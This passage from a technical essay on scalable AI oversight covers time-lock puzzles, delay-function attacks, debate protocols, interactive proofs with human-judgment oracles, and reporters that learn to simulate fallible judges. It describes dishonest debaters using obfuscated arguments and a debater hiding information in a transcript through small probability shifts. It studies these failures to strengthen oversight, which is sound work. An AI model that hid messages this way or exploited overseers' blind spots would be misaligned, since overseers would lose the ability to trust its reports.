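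Repeated squaring can serve as the slow part. Suppose a prover announces that ten squarings of 2, which give 2^1024, equal 71 modulo 253. The checker picks a random prime, such as 7. Dividing 1,024 by 7 gives 146 with remainder 2, so the prover sends 2^146 modulo 253, which is 31. The checker finds the remainder independently, which takes very little work, and confirms that 31^7 × 2^2 is 71 modulo 253. With realistic sizes, this takes the checker at most a few thousand multiplications, however many squarings the prover performs. The prover must commit to the answer before learning the prime, or a cheat could choose the proof first and work backward to a false answer.

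This scheme assumes that squaring is sequential and that nobody knows the factors of N. Whoever generated N must therefore have destroyed the factors, or the designers must use a different number system whose size nobody can compute. In return, a labeler needs no trapdoor, because someone else can do the squarings once and the labeler can check the result.

*Proofs of sequential work*, which Mohammad Mahmoody, Tal Moran and Salil Vadhan introduced in 2013, need a weaker assumption. The basic idea is to apply a hash function (a public scrambling function) to its own output T times. If the hash function behaves like a random function, nobody can know the input to one step before finishing the previous step, so the delay is provable. The prover also links the intermediate values together, and the checker inspects a few of them at random. But a prover can skip a small share of the steps with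 little risk of being caught. The same input can also have several valid outputs, so the proof shows that somebody spent the time but doesn't supply a single answer to use as a label.

The same three researchers had proved in 2011 that such a hash function can't, by itself, give a time-lock puzzle that takes more consecutive steps to solve than total steps to make. Labels that take little work to make therefore need more structure. *Time Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings* (2022) provides that structure without repeated squaring, by encoding a long computation so that everything except the output is hidden. Its puzzles work if some problems can't be solved much faster in parallel in the worst case, but the most efficient versions use very heavy cryptography.

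### How MinRoot lost its guarantee

Attackers can also exploit algebraic structure. MinRoot is a delay function that the Ethereum Foundation designed for its cryptocurrency network. Each round adds two numbers and takes a fifth root modulo a prime slightly larger than 2^254. Finding the root takes about 254 squarings in a row, while checking it takes three multiplications. A typical run has about 2^40 (a trillion) rounds. The designers claimed that even 2^128 processors could not compute the function more than twice as fast.

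In 2023, the foundation invited outside cryptographers to test this. Leurent, Mennink and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of MinRoot*, described a method that was 20 times as fast, using 2^29 processors and a memory of size 2^40. The method relies on the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. An attacker can store the roots of small primes and then try to write the target in terms of those primes.

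Suppose the modulus is 103 and the attacker has stored the fifth roots of 2 and 3, which are 17 and 24. To find the fifth root of 53, the attacker multiplies 53 by 2^5. This gives 1,696, which reduces to 48, or 2^4 × 3. The fifth root of 48 is then 17^4 × 24, which reduces to 21. Since multiplying by 2^5 doubled the root, the attacker halves 21 modulo 103 to get 62. The full attack tries a great many multipliers at once, on separate processors, until one gives a product of small primes.

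A chip built for MinRoot takes about 230 nanoseconds per round, so a trillion rounds take about three days. A twentyfold speedup would reduce that to three and a half hours. The estimate leaves out the time processors spend communicating, and Leurent and colleagues weren't sure that anyone could build such a machine. The attack also shortens each round without skipping any. But it disproved the assumption that finding a root is itself sequential, and several earlier delay functions also relied on that assumption.

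The attacker reuses the table of roots in every round, which is another case of amortized prediction. Repeated squaring has the same multiplicative property. If N and T stay fixed, multiplying the answers for starting numbers 2 and 3 gives the answer for 6. Developers who reuse N and T should therefore pick large random starting numbers, which rarely factor entirely into small primes.

### Factoring the modulus

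Storing the factors of N would be far more useful, because a reporter that had them could solve every later puzzle made with that N as easily as the puzzle's maker. Unlike squaring, factoring can run on many machines at once.

Two records in September 2026 show how far factoring has come. On September 3, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. The previous record, RSA-250, dated from 2020. kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, reports that the computation took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth around $414,000, and that Cognition's Devin agents helped adapt and tune the software. Lu estimated that this work made the longest stage about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known methods. On September 19, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude, as Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*,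 announced. That took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

Both used the number field sieve, a method from around 1990. It collects billions of relations among numbers with only small prime factors, then combines them to find p and q. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) concludes that AI sped up the engineering but did not change the algorithm. It estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit modulus would take about $30 million of computing, and that factoring a 2,048-bit modulus is still about 10^11 times beyond what is feasible. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys in November, but that 2,048-bit keys remain secure. Rumors of a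 2,048-bit break followed the US government's warning about cryptography in early December, but *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) found no public evidence for them.

A developer should therefore use an N of at least 2,048 bits. A fresh N for each question would also limit the damage from any single factorization, and generating two new primes takes an ordinary computer less than a second.

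### Sealing a verdict

Suppose the developers seal each of the engineer's verdicts in a time-lock puzzle that takes a trillion squarings to open. Rivest and colleagues noted that an adversary "could just guess K", the key inside the puzzle. For the 160-bit key they recommended, a guess succeeds about once in 10^48 tries. A verdict is much easier to guess, because it has only two possible values and the reporter can see the code it concerns. On ordinary code, the best predictor in the earlier example matched 99.5% of the engineer's verdicts using a million operations per verdict, and it can do the same when the verdicts are sealed.

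The full simulator, the translator and the lower-compute simulator in the SmartVault example all start from the question or from the predictor's state and never open the seal, so it doesn't change their errors, their operation counts or the range of λ in which the translator wins. The seal only slows down a reporter that copies the verdict out of the puzzle, and that kind of reporter was not the concern.

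Putting the delay inside the overseer's procedure doesn't help if the verdict doesn't depend on the result. If the engineer has to run a delay function before answering but would give the same answer whatever the function returned, a reporter can skip that step.

The function's output could instead affect what the engineer looks at. Suppose it selects 10 lines of a 100-line program, and the engineer rejects the program if any of those lines is wrong. A program with one bad line is then rejected 10% of the time. A reporter that always answers "accept" for such programs errs on 10% of them, and it can't avoid those errors without running the function, because the selection is otherwise effectively random to it. But the translator, which truthfully reports the flaw, disagrees with 90% of the labels. The developers could ask only about the selected lines, but then the translator would also need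 the function's output.

### When the delay binds

The delay is unavoidable when the question asks for the result of the slow computation. Suppose the vault's screen from the encrypted-message example instead shows a one-way function of the number produced by a trillion successive squarings, and the developers ask for that number. The predictor has to do the squarings to forecast the screen, probably with an attached program. The translator can then look the number up, while a simulator that starts from what a person sees must repeat all trillion steps. The labeler, who knows p and q, can answer almost at once.

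All four conditions hold for these questions. The mixed reporter still gets around this, as it did with encrypted messages, by translating on these questions and imitating a person on all others. The delay therefore protects only questions about the puzzle, which don't need an overseer.

Questions that need an overseer rarely have this form, partly because their answers tend to be stable. In the small example, by contrast, starting from 3 instead of 2 changes the tenth number from 71 to 26, and a solver who stops one squaring early learns nothing useful. The correctness of code usually doesn't depend on a long chain of steps in that way. Even the results of Stockfish's searches were regular enough for a network to approximate.

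The maker of a time-lock puzzle has a trapdoor, a secret shortcut to the answer, because they built N from the primes p and q. Designing a medicine or a business plan gives the designer no such shortcut for checking whether it is safe. If the true answer depends on a long computation, such as a detailed simulation, developers usually have to run the whole computation to get one label.

Planted flaws come closest, because a programmer who inserts a bug knows at once that the code is wrong, while a reviewer has to find it. The SmartVault operator similarly knew which camera flaw the theft relied on. But reviewers can search different parts of the program in parallel, so the work isn't sequential. Programmers who plant bugs also have habits that a trained reporter can learn.

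## Debates between AI systems before a judge

Overseers rarely have a trapdoor for checking the work they judge, but AI systems may be able to help them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and the developers train both by having a model debate copies of itself.

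"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge who asks where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, not a full list of each place's merits. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which may be true in some settings and false in others.

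In theory, debates between AI systems can let a judge settle questions far beyond its own ability, so debate looks like a good candidate for an overseer whose verdicts take a lot of computation to predict.

### A formula as a game

To find out how much a debate can settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm. The debaters, Alice and Bob, can then argue about a quantified formula such as this one:

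for some x, for every y, for some z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

Each variable is either true or false. Alice claims the whole formula is true, and Bob disputes it. They choose values for the variables in the order written. Alice chooses wherever the formula has "for some", and Bob chooses wherever it has "for every". The judge then puts the three values into the formula and checks the three clauses.

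Alice has to make x true, because otherwise Bob makes y false and the first clause fails. After Bob chooses y, Alice gives z the opposite value, which satisfies the other two clauses. Alice can always win, so the formula is true. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could give y the same value and make one of those two clauses fail, so the reordered formula is false.

The judge checks only one of the eight possible lines of play. With 100 variables there would be about 10^30 lines, and the judge would still check only one. The judge can leave the search for good moves to the players, because a side with a winning strategy has an answer to every move its opponent makes.

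PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long the computation takes. A fast program can turn any PSPACE problem into a quantified formula of this kind, so a debate between perfect players before a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. It can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could explore the whole game one branch at a time, reusing the same memory. This result is written DEBATE = PSPACE. Without debaters, the same judge could decide only the problems in P, and with a single debater offering evidence, only those in NP.

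Counting primes shows what the players have to know. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. Alice must say how many are in each half, and answers four and three. The second half has only two, so Bob disputes it. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the second range, where 13 is the only prime. After two more challenges, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. A range of 2^100 numbers would need only a hundred challenges. But Bob has to know the right count for each half, and finding it could take an enormous amount of computation.

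### Worst cases and typical questions

Deciding which side can win the game defined by an arbitrary quantified formula is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. If P and PSPACE differ, as most theorists believe, every fast predictor gets some formulas wrong. For PSPACE, worst-case hardness also implies average-case hardness, so under a slightly stronger assumption there are distributions of debate questions on which every fast predictor often fails.

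Those distributions come from mathematical encodings, and the questions developers ask may not resemble them. If the developers hold debates about ordinary code, and the verdicts agree with those of the engineer in the earlier example, a predictor using a million operations still matches 99.5% of them. Similarly, perfect play in turn-limited Go is a PSPACE problem on boards of growing size, and chess on larger boards is also very hard in general, but a network without explicit search came close to Stockfish's results on ordinary chess positions.

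### If honest play wins

Hardness may be the wrong thing to look for. If debate works as intended and the side defending the correct answer always wins, then every verdict is correct, and a reporter that knows the truth can predict the verdict without simulating the debate. For example, if the predictor has worked out that a program contains a subtle flaw, the direct translator will report the flaw, and so will the judge after the debate.

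A shortcut that predicts the verdicts of a sound debate does the developers no harm, because any method that matches those verdicts also answers the question correctly. Reporting the truth and simulating the debate give different answers only where the debate fails. Which of the two the reporter learns in training therefore depends on those failures, and making the debate longer or harder to simulate does not remove them.

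Debate can fail because of the judge. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Irving and colleagues also worried that a debate might rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Later theoretical work mostly avoids this problem by definition. It represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions, and counts an answer as correct if a long procedure that consults the oracle would produce it. A mistake that people make consistently then becomes part of the "correct" answer, which favors the human simulator.

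Debate can also fail because of the debaters. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and propose proofs by a single model instead.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) included a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The correct digit won on 88.9% of images, even though the dishonest player had nine wrong digits to choose from. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was especially easy, probably because the players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest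 player could not show the judge a gap where an 8 would have ink.

A reporter that knew the digits and always predicted that the true digit would win would match 88.9% of these verdicts. A reporter that had also learned the judge's mistakes on 4s and 9s would do better. This is the situation in Friedl and colleagues' theorem, where simulating the judge is the best policy because the judge's mistakes follow a learnable pattern.

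A computation-time penalty doesn't help much here. Suppose debate gives the wrong verdict on 2% of training questions, and a check that takes 10,000 operations can recognize three-quarters of them. A translator that takes a million operations disagrees with 2% of the labels. A reporter that translates, runs the check and reverses its answer when the check finds something disagrees with only 0.5%, using 1.01 million operations. The translator has the lower total only if

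λ × 10,000 > 0.015, so λ > 1.5 × 10^-6.

At that λ, the translator's million operations add 1.5 to its total, more than the loss of a reporter that gets every answer wrong, so no useful penalty would remove the exceptions.

The pattern of a judge's errors matters as well as their number, because a few recognizable errors can favor the simulator more than many random ones. Experiments with language models have mainly measured the number of errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites three such experiments, from 2023 and 2024, as some evidence that debate helps certain limited models judge other models' work more accurately. It also mentions a 2025 training method for mathematics in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

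### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. Dishonest debaters used a number of tricks, and the researchers found remedies for several. One trick was to make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

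Some researchers studying debate found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument has many steps and neither debater knows which few are wrong. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

Their simplest illustration uses factoring. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit RSA number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, so both debaters know the claim is false. Alice argues that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. Bob would have to factor the number to know which half to dispute. If he guesses, the debate almost always ends at a small range that contains no factor, and the judge finds nothing wrong.

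Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because Bob could explain that finding a number's factors is much harder than testing whether it is prime. But they could apparently build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. In such an argument, the dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that sounds reasonable and would probably be true if their answer were right, but has only about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that this subclaim supports the answer, defend it with another of the same kind, and so on. Honest arguments were also long. One had around thirty claims when less than half of it was written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to reach the right verdict.

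Verdicts are easy to predict even when nobody can find the flaw in an argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge checks one step that Bob picks at random. Alice wins 99.9% of the time, so a reporter that always predicts that she wins is almost always right, without knowing where the flaw is. If the judge instead rejects every argument of this kind, including honest ones, the verdict is just as easy to predict. The reporter doesn't have to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, because the judge can't. The translator, which reports that the number isn't prime, gets the higher loss.

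This problem does not arise in the theory because DEBATE = PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters themselves have the resources to verify. In the theory, this shrinks the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems with reasonably short proofs that a fast checker, which may use randomness, can verify.

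### Checking one step of a written argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accepted this limit and designed debates that work within it. The honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even if the opponent has unlimited power. The debate concerns a procedure of T steps, some of which ask for a human judgment. In the simplest version:

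1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob accepts the result or points to one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice wins.

In the theorem, each honest debater needs about T log T operations, while the judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is. The theorem assumes that people always answer the same question the same way, that the debaters can cross-examine independent copies of each other, and that a person with enough time could check the entire written argument. It also covers plans that Alice invents, if Alice can write out such an argument for them.

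*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s logic gates can answer a question, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For about a trillion gates, that is 43 bits, of which 40 identify the gate Bob disputes, one gives the gate's claimed output and two give its inputs. This theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

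People don't always give the same answer, so the 2023 paper has a second protocol. In its example, the procedure reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out those with clear flaws. Alice estimates a 75% chance that a person would call a study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't dispute it, the debaters jointly generate a random number, so that neither controls it, and use it with Alice's estimate to decide whether to treat the study as flawed. They then continue to the next step.

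This version also assumes that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments grows with K². Even when K is 1, one dispute takes about 20 million judgments with the constants in the paper's protocol. The machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and practical debates would presumably need far fewer judgments.

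Both theorems put an upper limit on how hard the verdict is to predict. When debate works, the verdict matches the procedure's output, which the honest debater finds by running the procedure. A predictor can run it too, without simulating the debate. Predicting the verdict therefore takes at most T steps, up to a logarithmic factor, and neither theorem shows that it takes even that many.

The debaters also need a good model of the judge, because they have to predict how people would answer at each step of training, when asking real people would take too long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the debaters can "very accurately simulate human judgements on any query", which may be too generous. Training such debaters would already involve building most of a human simulator.

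Debate helps reduce the time needed for labeling. If a one-minute check could replace the engineer's hour of review, 100,000 labels would take about ten months of working time instead of fifty years.

### Putting odds on the weak points

Writing out a whole argument may be impractical. Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, lets Alice expand only part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version, after an error in how an earlier preprint defined one of its assumptions. The debate goes as follows:

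1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if these conflict with Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, and loses if they conflict in the other direction.
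4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

The amounts at stake grow from round to round, so an honest Alice who loses early on can make up for it later.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose exactly one of four subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true, but maintains that the overall claim fails because one of them is false. If Alice bets that 75% is too low for one of them, and a human judgment settles the bet, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise. Her average gain is zero, so she doesn't benefit from obfuscation.

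But Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument in which every step has to be right, by casting a little doubt on each step. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. For example, ρ is 4 for a conclusion that follows the majority of published studies when two-thirds of them support it, and 99 for a conclusion that needs 99 subclaims to all be true.

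Under the main theorem, if Alice can correctly answer every subclaim and the argument is stable, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can keep Alice's average payoff close to that amount multiplied by the share of questions Alice answers correctly. This Bob may need more computation than Alice, by a factor that grows with q × 2^(3q) for q subclaims per level. That expression is about 16,000 for four subclaims and 10 billion for ten.

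The proof that such a Bob exists is an example of amortized prediction. It constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates until no test of Alice's size can distinguish them from the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. But the finished Bob is fairly small. If something of Alice's size can answer the questions, Bob's estimates must be nearly right. Otherwise, they are probabilities that Alice can't improve on. The earlier definition of shortcut resistance includes predictors like this, which are small but extremely hard to find.

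A second theorem describes the result of successful training, in which Alice settles on the best strategy against a Bob who adapts to it. Alice then answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. With ε at 1%, ρ at 4 and three levels, Alice may still be wrong on up to 5% of questions, and even this guarantee requires that the assumptions about stability and answerable subclaims each fail on no more than about one question in 25,600. The theorem doesn't limit how recognizable the wrong answers are, so a reporter could learn to reproduce them. As of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still called it an open question how to apply these ideas in practical training experiments.

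### A guarantee for every question

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol replaces the average guarantee with a guarantee for each question. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks whether the argument is too sensitive to errors. If it is, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and they continue with that subclaim. A human judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

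Suppose a conclusion holds if at least 50 of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so picking one of the 66 at random exposes an error more than a quarter of the time. With three levels like this, a debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64. About 300 debates are then enough to expose it 99% of the time, although the full argument has 99³, or nearly a million, final subclaims. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the conclusion, a single error could reverse it, so she loses even if the claim is true, and a reporter can predict that loss from the number 50 alone.

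Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which is the closest this work comes to ruling out shortcuts. When the sensitivity is ρ at each of d levels, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d human judgments, or 52 in the three-level case. With fewer, the checker would probably miss some set of judgments that could reverse the conclusion.

However, the bound applies only to a checker that learns about human judgment by asking. It assumes that people's answers can be arbitrary, but real answers follow patterns that a reporter can learn in training. A reporter that has learned these patterns, or one that knows the truth from the predictor's state, can guess the verdict without first asking 52 questions.

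### Verdicts and transcripts

Debaters have some freedom in what they say even when the truth determines the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom in the 2023 protocol that uses estimated probabilities. Alice's estimates only have to be close to correct, so Alice can shift them slightly to encode an unrelated fact in the transcript and still win. Each shift reveals very little, but the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest checking for small errors that persist over many rounds, which makes it harder to encode information this way.

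A transcript can therefore be much harder to predict than the verdict. But training the reporter to reproduce transcripts wouldn't protect the overseer, because the direct translator couldn't predict the debaters' arbitrary choices either. Those choices also carry no information about the question, so transcripts used as labels fail the third condition.

### Reporters that debate each other

One proposal for the SmartVault problem used debate to slow down human simulators. Several reporters, each starting from different random settings, would argue about how to explain the predictor's forecasts, and a human judge would reward them. Debating was expected to require disproportionately more computation from simulators than from translators.

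They reasoned partly that reporters would see only the predictor's later, more abstract layers, so a simulator couldn't reuse the computation in the earlier ones. But the simulator that Christiano and colleagues described needs only the actions and the predicted video. Hiding the earlier layers would hardly slow it down, and might remove information that a translator needs.

They also argued that translators would quickly agree because they all read the same facts, while simulators would struggle to agree on a false story. This seems doubtful, because simulators trained on the same labels imitate the same people and so should tend to make the same mistakes. The proposers recognized that if the simulators converged on nearly identical models of people, the debate would be no better than using a single reporter.

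Their best argument was that opponents could look for inconsistencies by asking what would have happened under different actions, or by pointing out that a reporter never reports tampering and a safe diamond together. A translator has no false story to defend, so these questions should take it little extra work. But the advantage depends on how much work the questions add for the simulator, which might learn during training which stories survive the usual objections. In one case the proposers gave, answering objections, staying consistent and agreeing with the other simulators each make simulation ten times slower, or a thousand times slower overall. Training would still favor a simulator that started out 10^20 times smaller than the translator.

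## Interactive proofs that treat human judgment as a black box

Debate needs two capable models, one of them honest. An *interactive proof* needs only one model, and nobody has to trust it. A powerful *prover* makes a claim, and a weak *verifier* asks it questions and then accepts or rejects. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The verifier must finish in polynomial time and may flip coins. Two properties define such a proof system:

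- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover gets the verifier to accept with probability greater than some δ.

A δ of 1/3 is low enough, because the verifier can repeat the proof with fresh coins and accept only if every run succeeds. After 40 runs, the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim is about one in 10^19.

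Soundness depends on questions that the prover cannot foresee. Suppose a prover claims that four combinations of true and false satisfy the formula "x or y", when only three do. The verifier could try all four, but it couldn't do that with 100 variables. It can instead write true as 1, false as 0 and "x or y" as the polynomial x + y − xy, which has the right value for every combination. The polynomial also has values at numbers that mean nothing in the original formula, such as x = 37. Working modulo 101, the proof goes as follows:

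1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true sum is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. A prover claiming 4 has to send something else, such as the constant 2.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 37, and asks the prover to justify the value 2 there. The true value is 38. The false formula matches the true one at only one of the 101 possible values of x.
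3. The prover now has to send a formula in y for x = 37. The true one is 37 − 36y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 38. To support its earlier 2, the prover might send the constant 1.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 50, and computes x + y − xy without help. The result is 55, so it rejects.

A cheating prover escapes detection with probability at most 2/101, and a larger prime makes that chance negligible. With 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 rounds and evaluates the polynomial once. In 1992, Adi Shamir used an extension of this method to prove that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. A single untrusted prover can therefore settle everything a debate can, provided the verifier can evaluate the formula at any numbers it chooses.

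### A person inside the formula

Human judgment does not meet that condition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model that writes a long legal contract, where a passage is correct if a human expert would approve it. They represent the expert as an oracle, a fixed function that takes a question and returns yes or no. The prover and the verifier can both query the oracle, but neither can see how it reaches its answers. The verifier aims to use far fewer queries than the full review would require.

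Suppose x and y record whether the contract includes each of two optional clauses, and the formula is true if the expert finds the result fair. The expert can judge all four versions of the contract. But x = 37 and y = 50 don't describe a contract, so the verifier can't carry out the last step of the proof.

A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold for every oracle. In 1994, Richard Chang and colleagues proved that the theorem IP = PSPACE fails for a random oracle with probability 1, so it does not relativize. The corresponding theorem for debate does relativize, because the judge evaluates the formula only at true and false.

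The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute holds, as a rule of thumb, that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. A result relativizes if it still holds when all parties can query the same black box, called an oracle, whatever that oracle computes. The team reasons that people can answer questions, but nobody can write a person's judgment as a formula and evaluate it at arbitrary numbers. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what abilities future AI systems will have, and an oracle can represent those too. The rule has less force when an ordinary program can do the checking, as with a formal mathematical proof.

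### No answer without asking

No one has proved the hardness of Rule 30, one-way functions or repeated squaring. A simple counting argument does prove hardness for a *random oracle*, a function drawn uniformly from all possible functions.

There are eight yes-or-no questions that are three bits long, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible oracles, one for each way of answering them. Asking seven of the questions narrows the 256 oracles down to two, which differ only on the eighth. Both are equally likely, so any guess at the eighth answer is right half the time, however much computing power the guesser has. The same argument works for questions of any length, because each oracle has a twin that differs only on one unasked question.

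A trained network might still have stored something about the answers, so a full argument must also count the possible networks. A single predictor that doesn't consult the oracle matches at least 60% of N random answers with probability at most e^(−0.02N). At most 2^b predictors can be described in b bits, so the probability that any of them reaches 60% is at most 2^b × e^(−0.02N). This is vanishingly small for 10^15 questions and networks of 10^13 bits, so for almost every random oracle, all of these networks score below 60%. That includes networks that no training run would ever find, as the definition of shortcut resistance requires.

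This holds for random functions, and applying it to people would be an assumption. A random oracle gives unrelated answers to two questions that differ only by a comma, while a person nearly always gives the same answer to both. Treating a person as a black box restricts what a proof system may use, but the person's answers still have patterns.

A protocol that works for every oracle also works for people, as long as they answer consistently. But a proof that no protocol works for a random oracle does not rule out one that works for people, because their answers may have regularities that a protocol can use. Experiments are needed to measure how regular those answers are.

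### When every answer matters

Relativizing proofs with a single prover are severely limited. Suppose a procedure asks an expert 1,000 yes-or-no questions and accepts if the number of yes answers is even. Changing any one answer reverses the output.

Suppose the correct output is "accept" and an honest prover convinces the verifier of it. If the expert's answer to one randomly chosen question is then changed, the correct output becomes "reject". A cheating prover can still send the same messages as before by running the honest prover's program with the old answer to that question. The verifier can detect the change only by asking the expert that question. If it asks 100 of the 1,000 questions, it misses the change 90% of the time. To accept at least 99% of true claims and at most 1% of false ones, it must ask at least 980.

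*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a general version for the random oracle model (ROM). For any t, some computations of t steps have no interactive proof in which the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the verifier runs for longer than the computation and the prover sends very long messages. It also holds when the proof only has to resist cheating by efficient programs, so cryptography doesn't get around it.

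*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) changes the oracle by supposing that the expert digitally signs each answer. Anyone can then check that an answer is genuine without asking again. The prover collects all 1,000 signed answers and gives a short proof that they lead to the claimed output. The method works for every procedure, including ones that depend on every answer. It requires a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output, and a signer who signs only genuine answers and keeps the signing key secret. Verification becomes much faster, but the expert still has to answer all 1,000 questions once.

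### Spot checks on robust procedures

Chen and colleagues restrict the procedure rather than the oracle. They call a procedure *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Changing one answer can change which questions the procedure asks later, so the definition compares each answer in the altered run with the oracle's real answer to the same question.

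In their most efficient protocol for robust procedures:

1. The prover runs the whole procedure and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, after which it can't alter any entry without detection.
3. It proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. This is ordinary computation with no oracle in it, so standard proof systems apply.
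4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is false, robustness guarantees that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. If ε is 1% and the verifier asks 200 questions, the chance that it misses every wrong answer is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. The verifier needs 200 questions for this bound whether the full procedure involves ten thousand questions or ten billion.

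Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. Developers might increase robustness by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority answer of several people. Prover-estimator debate requires a similar condition, stability, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on the same kind of assumption.

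Nobody has yet established which realistic oversight tasks are robust. The verifier also needs a written description of the procedure. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about tasks that people don't know how to perform at all.

Their other protocol drops robustness and requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all the questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random number u and checks whether F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u). If F is wrong anywhere, it disagrees with the true answers at almost every number, so a single question is enough. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but computing the extension requires the whole database. A person can't answer a question halfway between two contracts, so the method doesn't yet apply to human judgment. Chen and colleagues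 present it as a first step toward oracles that a simple model could learn.

### Rewinding the prover

Unlike most provers in cryptography, an AI model runs on a machine that the verifier can control. Guan and colleagues use this control to avoid cryptography, so their method doesn't depend on unproved assumptions that a new algorithm might disprove.

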